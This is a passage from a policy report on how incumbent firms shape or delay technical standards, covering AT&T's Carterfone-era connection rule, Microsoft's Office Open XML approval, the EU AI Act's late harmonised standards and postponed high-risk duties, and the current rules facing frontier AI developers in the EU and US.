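AT&T could set connection rules without winning a committee vote because it owned the telephone network. Until 1968 its rules generally prohibited customers from attaching other companies' equipment. That year the FCC struck down the ban in a case about the Carterfone, which linked two-way radios to telephone lines. In January 1969 AT&T introduced a new rule that let customers connect outside equipment electrically, but only through a protective device rented from the telephone company. Equipment supplied by AT&T did not need the device, even if it was identical to the outside equipment.

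AT&T argued that faulty equipment could put dangerous voltages on the line or disturb other people's calls. A National Academy of Sciences panel agreed in 1970 that uncontrolled connections could harm the network, but the panel concluded that technical standards, backed by a certification scheme, could protect it adequately.

No such scheme existed, so the connecting devices remained compulsory while advisory committees and regulators worked on a replacement. In 1975 the FCC adopted rules that let manufacturers register equipment after showing that it would not harm the network. State regulators and telephone companies challenged the rules in court, and the full scheme did not take effect until October 1977.

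In this case, the lack of a technical standard slowed AT&T's rivals but not AT&T. For almost nine years, the rivals had to sell equipment that cost customers extra to connect, and AT&T gained from every year without agreement. Some manufacturers designed around the rule. Early computer modems, for example, often had a cradle for the telephone handset so that they could send data as sound without being connected to the wiring.

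Litton, which sold office switchboards, convinced a jury that AT&T had imposed the device in bad faith. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983, and the tripled damages exceeded $270 million. Such awards may deter other incumbents, but they came too late to help the excluded companies compete. The decisive rulings came 11 years after the boiler letter, eight years after the packed meeting and 14 years after AT&T introduced its rule.

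### A standard approved in a hurry

In 2006 ISO and IEC approved OpenDocument, a file format for text documents and spreadsheets that any company could build into its software. Some governments were considering a requirement to use standard formats, which threatened sales of Microsoft Office. Microsoft took its own format, Office Open XML, to Ecma International, another standards body. Ecma approved the specification, which was about 6,000 pages long, in December 2006 and submitted it to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure that skips the usual drafting stages.

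The format failed its first vote in September 2007. It needed two-thirds of participating countries' votes and got 53 percent, and 26 percent of all votes were against it, just over the limit of a quarter. The countries also submitted about 3,500 comments. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with them, but ran out of time and settled most of the proposed changes in a bulk vote without discussing them. Countries then had a month to change their original votes. Support among participating countries rose to 75 percent and opposition fell to 14 percent of all votes, so the format passed.

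An unusual number of Microsoft's allies joined the process to standardize its Office Open XML document format. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before its vote. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, an offer Microsoft called a mistake. The Swedish standards body cancelled the result, officially because one company had voted more than once. Around ten countries also upgraded their membership of the ISO/IEC committee before the first international vote, and most of them supported the format.

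Some of the changed votes had an innocent explanation, since Microsoft and Ecma had accepted many corrections. IBM and other supporters of OpenDocument also lobbied hard against Microsoft's format. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the approval, but ISO and IEC rejected their appeals. The European Commission asked national standards bodies about the voting while it investigated Microsoft, but it never ruled that the company's conduct in the standards process had broken competition law.

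Microsoft sold Office throughout, so the vote affected customers' willingness to buy it rather than its release. The haste affected the standard's quality. ISO and IEC approved a "strict" version of the format alongside a "transitional" one that kept many old Office features. Microsoft's software could not save files in the strict version until Office 2013.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards supporting the EU AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of the committee's members in *Bias baked in* (2025). Of these, 55 percent worked for corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

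Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, then added others from posts, conference biographies and similar sources. It could not confirm every name, and some members do not advertise their role. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the count covered at most about 70 percent of them. The group saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants may have more to gain from advertising their membership than civil servants do.

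The largest technology companies can also be a minority in a body where most representatives are corporate. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European firms. About 13 people, nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives and 9 percent of everyone the group found, worked for American corporations. They included current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. The group did not name anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic, which fits the interview evidence that OpenAI is largely absent from such bodies.

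The European Commission later cited a different result, from a questionnaire that a committee task group sent to members in March 2025. The answers suggested that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the total. The two surveys may classify people differently, since a self-employed consultant could count as a consultancy in one and an independent expert in the other. Neither is a complete public register, so the balance is uncertain.

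Counting members also gives little idea of who does the work. One official told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people on a national AI committee follow the work closely and at most five write the standards. A company with offices in several countries can join several national committees, while a small firm may struggle to send someone to even one. An anonymous expert recalled hearing similar opinions from people representing seven countries, then realising they all had the same line manager.

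Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position the national committee agreed on, so this gives the company influence over those countries' positions but not control of their votes.

### A dispute that took a year

The best evidence on whether companies have slowed JTC 21 concerns its standard on quality management, the internal procedures that keep a company's products within the law. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of JTC 21's work on quality management.

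Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. The European Commission agreed that the standard was unsuitable, saying that it defines "risk" as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 eventually decided to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary.

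The dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year. The available evidence suggests that large companies wanted a text that was easier to comply with, and that the delay arose because other members would not accept it. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected the companies of delaying JTC 21 on purpose because they preferred to work at ISO and IEC, but adopting the existing standard would have been quicker than writing a new one.

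It is also unclear whether the dispute gave anyone an advantage over a competitor. Corporate Europe Observatory warns that delay creates uncertainty for smaller companies, which need the standards to understand the law. This is plausible, since a large company can pay lawyers to interpret the law without the standards. But the group does not identify any AI product that reached the market late because of the dispute. JTC 21 has missed its deadlines for several other reasons.

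### What the Ombudsman decided

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members or the minutes of its meetings. Their code of conduct generally bars participants from revealing who else took part or who they work for. Even the European Commission can't look up the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each of them.

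Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this in July 2025. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision of 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, found none. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it meaningfully reviews their work before approving it. But the Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to use its powers to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

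The decision concerns how the Commission supervised the process. It does not settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21, and an ombudsman does not decide whether competitors have broken antitrust law.

The law on transparency is also unsettled. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), points out that the Court has not decided whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission maintains that it does not. EU lawmakers could require more openness when they consider the Commission's proposal for a new standardisation regulation. Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation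 Regulation 1025/2012*.

Disclosing who employs each member would make it easier to notice when people from several countries represent the same company. That alone would not have exposed the boiler scheme, since James's job was not secret. Hydrolevel also needed to know who had drafted the letter, which is a reason to publish records of the work as well as members' names.

### Why companies are on the committees at all

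The European Commission argues that companies belong in JTC 21 because turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes detailed knowledge of the products. Companies will also be the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider.

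A boiler committee without anyone from the boiler industry would probably write a worse code, which is a good reason to include companies, but it doesn't justify hiding whom the experts work for. Members from the industry can declare their interests and leave a decision to others when it affects a competitor's product.

The consensus rules are a second safeguard. A company can argue for its preferred text, but other members can object, as they did to ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft still goes through public comment and a vote by national members. A body representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and trade unions and consumer groups take part in the committee's work.

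These rules make it hard for one company to get its way openly. They work less well if the company has allies in many national committees, as the votes on Office Open XML showed, or if few other members have time to read the drafts.

For AI standards, the Commission has added its own supervision. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge describe the Commission's involvement as exceptional and warn that such intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting more broadly. Supervision also lets the Commission reject a text that favours industry too much, although a rejection would add to the delay.

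### When capture leads to delay, speed or weak rules

An incumbent's aims in a standards committee depend largely on what happens if the committee does nothing. Steel conduit makers and AT&T could tolerate long delays because the existing rules already favoured their products. Large cement producers are in a similar position when competing with clinker-free cements.

An incumbent that needs a standard has an incentive to finish it quickly. Microsoft wanted to keep government customers, and the mobile companies that brought 5G forward wanted to start selling. The chair of ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, said of industry in general, "The more commitment we have from the industry the faster it goes" (Kroet 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*).

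A firm is most likely to seek weak rules when they will restrict its own products. JTC 21's chair told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards that describe best practice to ones with enforceable requirements. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that campaigners accuse large technology companies of lobbying the Commission to water down the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which is separate from JTC 21's work.

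Frontier AI companies do not yet have the kind of rule that protected steel conduit. A new developer can release a model without waiting for a standard, so established developers cannot keep competitors out of the market by stalling a committee. That could change if governments or large customers began to require certification under a standard that existing models met and new designs did not. Until then, incumbents have more to gain from standards that require little of them. They also gain from delays in standard-setting if lawmakers postpone the companies' legal duties until the standards are ready.

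## When standards are late, the legal duty is postponed

A late standard can delay the rule instead of the product. When a law depends on technical details that a committee has not finished, lawmakers can either enforce the law without them or wait. If they wait, companies usually keep selling, so the delay does not act as a moratorium.

| | Table saws in the US | Internet-connected devices in the EU | High-risk AI systems in the EU |
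|---|---|---|---|
| What was allowed meanwhile? | Sale with or without a blade-stopping device | Sale without the new cybersecurity duties | Sale without the high-risk duties |
| Was the document late? | The mandatory rule never arrived | Yes, the standards came too late for the original date | Yes, the standards missed two deadlines |
| Was the product late? | No | No | No known case |
| Who could go ahead anyway? | Any manufacturer | Any manufacturer | Any provider |
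| How did the wait end? | The regulator withdrew its proposal in 2025 | The duties took effect in August 2025, a year late | It continues, with duties due in December 2027 and August 2028 |

### Table saws: 22 years without a rule

A table saw's blade sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood past it by hand. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* dates SawStop, a system that detects contact with flesh and stops the blade, to 1999. In April 2003, its inventor, Stephen Gass, and several colleagues petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on new table saws.

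American law made the rule hard to write. Since 1981, the CPSC has had to rely on a voluntary standard instead of issuing its own if the voluntary one would adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to comply. Table saws already had a voluntary standard that called for blade guards, and the industry improved the guards while the petition was pending. The CPSC therefore had to show that even the improved guards, which users can take off, did not reduce the risk enough.

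The CPSC's commissioners voted to start work on a rule in July 2006, but four days later the agency no longer had enough members to act. The formal record in the Federal Register (2025) begins with a notice in October 2011. In May 2017 the CPSC proposed a test in which a probe, standing in for a finger, approaches the spinning blade at one metre per second. The saw would pass if it cut the probe no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. The agency published a supplementary proposal in November 2023 and withdrew the entire proposed rule on 29 September 2025. To revive the rule, it would have to start again with a new proposal.

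Manufacturers could sell saws without the device throughout those 22 years, and Gass's company sold saws with it. The National Consumers League, a campaign group, estimates that blades injure 54,850 Americans a year, including 4,000 who lose fingers or other body parts. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports this estimate and a yearly cost of more than $4 billion. The rule would have prevented only some of these injuries, because it covered only new saws and people keep old ones for decades.

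The duty to defer to voluntary standards explains only part of the delay. Gass held patents on the technology, so a mandatory rule might have forced competitors to pay for a licence. When the CPSC announced it was dropping this and several other rules, its acting chairman objected to rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". He did not name SawStop, but a German company had owned it since 2017. In *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings*, the agency also noted that some of its proposals had been pending for years without final action, apparently as a reason for withdrawing them.

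### Connected devices: one extra year

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive covers almost anything with a radio in it, from phones to baby monitors. In 2021 the European Commission used it to impose cybersecurity duties on internet-connected devices from 1 August 2024. Manufacturers would have to make sure their devices didn't harm networks, and many would also have to protect personal data and guard against fraud.

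A manufacturer could check its own device if it followed a harmonised standard that the Commission had cited. Without such a standard, it would need an assessment from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government to check products. If the duties had started on time without standards, manufacturers across the industry would have needed these assessments at the same time. Devices could then have missed their launch dates because no notified body was free to assess them.

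The Commission avoided this by postponing the duties to 1 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC published the standards in August 2024, just after the original date, and the Commission cited them in January 2025, with restrictions. For example, a device that lets its owner go without a password does not get the full benefit of the citation, so its manufacturer may still need a notified body to assess it.

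This postponement worked roughly as its supporters would have hoped. The standards arrived six months before the new date, the Commission did not move the date again, and the duties took effect. But companies could sell devices for another year without having to meet those duties.

### The AI Act's missing standards

The AI Act classes two groups of AI systems as "high-risk". The first covers sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, assessing students or deciding who gets an essential service. The second covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts, where a failure could endanger people. The companies that put these systems on the market, called providers, must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

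The Act leaves the practical meaning of "appropriate" to harmonised standards. The European Commission's revised request to the standards bodies confirms that a system following a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
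| August 2025 | They miss the second |
| October 2025 | They adopt exceptional measures to speed up drafting |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| June 2026 | Parliament and the Council approve the postponement |
| July 2026 | The postponement takes effect, and CEN and CENELEC publish the first standard |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |
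| December 2027 | Duties begin for the listed uses |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for AI in regulated products |

*AI Act* (2025), a European Parliamentary Research Service timeline last updated in October 2026, lists both deadlines. Neither was realistic. The first allowed 23 months in a system where the average standard takes 6.1 years from request to citation. For about the first seven months, JTC 21, the drafting committee, worked from a bill whose content Parliament and the Council had not yet agreed on. The EU published the final text only nine months before the deadline. The Commission set the second deadline in June 2025, about two months before it fell due.

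Slow consensus contributed to the delay. The argument over whether to adopt an existing international standard delayed the work on quality management alone by more than a year. But the committee would probably have missed the April 2025 deadline even without any disagreements.

### Cutting corners to catch up

In October 2025 the boards that oversee technical work at CEN and CENELEC adopted two changes to make up time, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If national members approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the usual formal vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

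Some objected that the measures bypassed consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft for final comments, and that every national member could still take part in the enquiry.

ISO and IEC also allow skipping the last vote if the draft needs no technical changes after the enquiry. The more serious change was that CEN and CENELEC said that when they skipped the vote, they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a trade union or a small company pointed out a flaw, the committee could therefore publish the flawed text and promise to fix it later. This weakens consensus, because members whose objections have to wait have less influence over the version that companies will use first.

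A company can use an imperfect standard, and the committee can revise it later. The 802.11n Wi-Fi drafts and the FDA's draft stent guidance were useful before they were final. Mistakes in a standard that protects people's rights are harder to correct afterwards, because someone may already have lost a job or a visa.

The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management, the subject that had caused the year-long argument. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication later that month. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October. The citation took three months, compared with an average of 1.2 years for the steps after a European standard is published. The whole process, from request to citation, took three years and five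 months, a little over half the European average.

EN 18286 specifies the procedures a provider should maintain. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), these include measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But a company can have excellent procedures and still not know how much testing a recruitment system needs. Other standards are supposed to supply more of that detail, but in late October 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service reported that they were all still in development.

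### Moving the dates

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, giving companies an extra 16 and 12 months. The Council of the European Union (2026) records that Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied.

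The Commission had instead proposed that the duties start a fixed time after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). The delay would have been six months for the listed uses and 12 months for AI in products. If that confirmation never came, the duties would have started anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

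*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates. They chose the latest dates that the Commission's plan would have allowed. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the tools were ready, the duties on listed uses would have started in July 2027 under its plan, five months earlier than they now will.

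But the Commission's plan would also have given companies on the committee a reason to stall. Until 2 June 2027, six months before the final date, each month of delay in preparing the tools could have postponed the duties for providers of listed systems by a month. With a fixed date, a late standard leaves those providers with the same duties and less help in meeting them, so a company that wants the presumption of conformity has a reason to finish the work.

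That incentive depends on companies believing the date won't move again. The original August 2026 date was also fixed, and lawmakers approved its postponement only about five weeks before it arrived. A company that doubts lawmakers will keep the December 2027 date has less reason to prepare or to help finish the standards.

Business groups disagreed about which approach was better. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates, while SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the duties to wait for standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. Large companies may mainly want a date to plan around because they can pay lawyers to interpret the Act, while small ones need guidance on how to comply.

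### Why the law could have applied without standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary. The Act sets the duties, and a provider can show compliance by other means. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with or without a standard. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could have written its own risk assessment, tested the software for bias, documented the results and put the software on sale in August 2026.

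The EU has applied other parts of the Act without harmonised standards. The duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, although the Commission had not even requested standards for them. The postponing regulation also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't intended to make such images but foreseeably could, the provider must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That phrase is about as vague as "appropriate" accuracy, yet the ban took effect without a harmonised standard on 2 December 2026, about five months after lawmakers adopted it.

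Two important exceptions resembled the problem with connected devices. A provider of certain biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for such standards. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. Some makers of regulated products can likewise avoid an outside assessment only if they follow standards or specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems.

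In August 2026 those makers would have had no cited standards to follow, and the notified bodies were not ready either. Only a body designated for AI could have carried out the assessment, and EU countries were late in setting up the authorities that designate such bodies. A facial recognition company could have built a compliant system and found nobody qualified to certify it. Enforcing the Act on time could therefore have created a de facto moratorium on these systems.

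Lawmakers postponed the duties and also addressed the shortage of notified bodies directly. For 18 months from July 2026, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in those products while they apply for designation under the AI Act. Lawmakers could have combined a measure like this with a delay for biometrics and regulated products only, but they also postponed the duties for recruitment software and other systems that needed no outside assessment.

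### The case for postponing

Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not reasonably prepare for duties that nobody had explained. For example, the Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative". A company building an exam-marking system might test it on students from five countries and find out later that the authorities had expected ten. Authorities in 27 countries might also interpret the same words differently, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

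The regulation gives much the same reasons. According to its preamble, the burden was heavier than lawmakers had expected because standards, specifications, guidance and national authorities were late. The Commission originally estimated that compliance would cost a company at most 10,000 euros, but by 2025 it accepted that several of the costs behind that estimate could be higher. It estimated that the later dates would save businesses between 68 million and 204 million euros in administrative costs. That estimate does not include harm to people whom a badly tested system might treat unfairly, and the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment.

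The argument is strongest for small companies. A company that guesses wrong may have to rebuild its product when the standard arrives, which a small company may not be able to afford. Yet Niestadt reports that small and medium-sized companies that answered the Commission's consultation asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) says that the Commission's October 2026 reform proposals would also give smaller companies more representation in standard-setting.

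### What the delay rewards

Postponement puts companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline at a disadvantage to those that ignored it. A careful provider may have paid for testing, records and legal advice, while a competitor that did nothing got another 16 months to comply. If companies conclude that deadlines are usually postponed, fewer of them will prepare for the next one.

The delay also lets more products avoid the duties for longer than 16 months. Under the Act's grace period, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. The regulation clarifies that having one unit on the market is enough to qualify. For example, a company that sold its first copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting the duties, while a rival that launched the same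 kind of system in January 2028 would have to comply from the first sale.

Each month of postponement therefore exempts another month's launches, and companies have a reason to rush products out before the deadline. The exemption may not last long for software that changes often, but providers and authorities will probably argue over which changes are significant enough to end it. Providers and users of exempt systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

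Waiting also gave lawmakers a chance to reduce the duties. The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or to improve performance generally does not count unless its failure would endanger people. It also takes most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach. Machinery makers now depend instead on matching requirements that the Commission must write into machinery law but has not yet written. These should apply by 2 August 2028.

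Some of these changes may be sensible. A washing machine that uses AI to save water probably doesn't need the same treatment as an AI system that stops a lift. But campaigners who wanted the original rules had to defend them again two years after winning them. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, opposed the delay and several other changes, according to Niestadt. Corporate Europe Observatory, which had counted JTC 21's members, and a German campaign group called the proposal "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

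Companies benefited from the postponement, but it is less clear that they slowed the standards to obtain it. Business groups lobbied openly for later dates, and companies hold many of the committee's seats. But the original deadlines were so short that the committee would almost certainly have missed them anyway, and the largest technology companies' association preferred fixed dates to ones tied to the standards.

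### Whether anyone held a product back

There is no publicly documented case of a company withholding a high-risk AI system in Europe because the standards were missing. The Act would not have required a company to do so, because the high-risk duties were not due to apply until August 2026 and lawmakers postponed them before then. Companies could go on selling recruitment and exam-marking software, subject to the Act's bans and other laws such as data protection law.

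Companies sometimes withhold AI products from Europe for legal reasons, and they tend to say so. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features there and blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms. Meta postponed its AI assistant the same year after Ireland's data protection authority objected to its plans for training on users' posts. If missing standards had kept a company's recruitment system off the market, the company could have given lawmakers that example in 2025 and 2026. The regulation's reasons for postponing the duty instead concern compliance costs, legal uncertainty and unprepared authorities.

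The missing standards might also have had effects that left no public record. A start-up might have avoided medical or recruitment software because it could not tell what complying with the rules would cost, or an investor might have put money into a less regulated business. A hospital might have postponed a purchase until the supplier could point to a standard, as some businesses did with early 802.11n equipment. The lack of a known case is therefore good evidence that the missing standards did not stop finished products, but weaker evidence that they did not discourage anyone from starting to develop one.

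## What present AI standards require of frontier developers

The AI Act's postponed duties cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter, which already applies, covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

An unfinished standard could hold back a frontier model if the model needed a shared interface, if the law barred its release until the standard was finished, if governments refused to buy it until then, or if customers insisted on a certificate. As of December 2026, developers don't have to wait for any of these reasons.

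| Channel | What exists in late 2026 | Must a new model wait for a standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Protocols that companies publish themselves | No |
| Legal gate | Duties on developers in the EU and some US states | No |
| Certification | ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI | No, though a customer may ask for a certificate |
| Procurement | Voluntary federal testing and general security rules | No |

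### Interfaces and certificates

Roberts and Ziosi found in interviews that a language model needs little from other companies' models. Agents need more from other companies because they use their software to carry out tasks. A shared way to connect a model to a calendar or a database saves each developer from writing its own. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it within five months. An ISO/IEC project started the same day would probably still have been at the working-draft stage by then.

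The best-known certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks a company uses to control its AI work. The company must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, audit itself and fix any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the management system, normally for three years with yearly checks.

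An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the organisation. The standard contains no test that a model must pass and no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company can release several generations of models under one certificate. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, nearly two years after it first released Claude. The certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission judged the standard unsuitable for that purpose.

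Roberts and Ziosi found that companies are beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001 but that most international AI standards have few adopters. Their interviewees doubted that certifying individual models would work, because developers change models so often that a certificate could soon lose its value. Customers also have limited power to make developers get certified. In some industries, a few dominant buyers can require certification of every supplier, but the buyers of general-purpose AI are spread across the economy, so a hospital that demands a certificate may delay its own purchase without delaying the model's release.

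### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

EU law requires a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

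According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Notification can happen during training, but it is not a request for permission, and the developer does not have to stop while officials read the notice.

A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission began work on it in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the experts published the code on 10 July, about ten weeks late. The delay did not postpone the duties, which began on 2 August.

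The code took a little over nine months, far less than a harmonised standard usually takes, partly because the experts could settle the text without consensus among all participants. Lawmakers did not postpone the duties when the code was late, but they later did postpone those for high-risk systems. This suggests that postponement is a political choice.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. Meta can still operate in Europe, because a developer can use other adequate means to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission then assesses those means.

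By October 2026 the Commission had still not asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool for compliance, but that only a harmonised standard can provide the presumption of conformity. Developers can still release models without a harmonised standard, but they have less legal certainty, so a cautious company might spend more on lawyers or delay a feature by a few weeks.

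For the first year, the Commission treated companies that had signed the code but not fully implemented it as acting in good faith. The Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

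The AI Office can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is the closest the Act comes to a legal barrier to frontier AI, but officials would have to use it against a particular model, and a committee's failure to finish a standard would not trigger it.

Outside testing could become a bottleneck if the EU made it a condition of release. The AI Office has held a workshop on what qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If a law required a qualified evaluator before anyone had agreed on the qualifications, developers could face the same problem as makers of facial recognition systems, who had no notified body to assess their products.

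### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

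The law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If no suitable standard exists, the developer has less to incorporate, but it can still publish its framework and release its model. The developer writes the framework itself, so it decides when the framework is ready.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill legislators originally passed would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version they agreed on with Hochul largely follows California in requiring disclosure and incident reporting. Even the original ban would have depended on how dangerous the model was, so an unfinished standard would not have triggered it.

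### Voluntary testing in the United States

NIST's main document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, was published in January 2023 and is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organisation to decide how to apply them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that standards bodies had until then focused on terminology and on AI in general, with little specifically about frontier safety.

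NIST has since turned to measuring models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades their performance in selected areas. Good measurements could eventually support a standard, because a committee cannot set a limit on something nobody knows how to measure. For now, a poor grade has no legal effect on a model's release.

The US government's AI centre started at NIST as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and in February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. By November it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office,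 which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

The closest thing to a wait before release in the United States comes from a June 2026 executive order, which set up classified tests of models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to a model that meets the threshold before they release it to their first "trusted partners".

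Taking part is voluntary, and 30 days is short compared with the 36 months that ISO allows for a standard. Government agencies run the whole process, so a company cannot prolong it by withholding consent on a committee. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalised the testing framework in August. The White House did not release it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of September, technology executives signed another voluntary framework, for self-regulation, according to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026).

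Federal buyers have not waited for AI safety standards either. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates government purchases, announced deals offering ChatGPT and Claude to federal agencies for a dollar. Cloud services generally need a security authorisation before agencies can use them, but that authorisation relies on existing NIST security controls. By contrast, agencies had to wait for NIST's post-quantum encryption standards.

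### Why researchers advise standards bodies to stay behind the frontier

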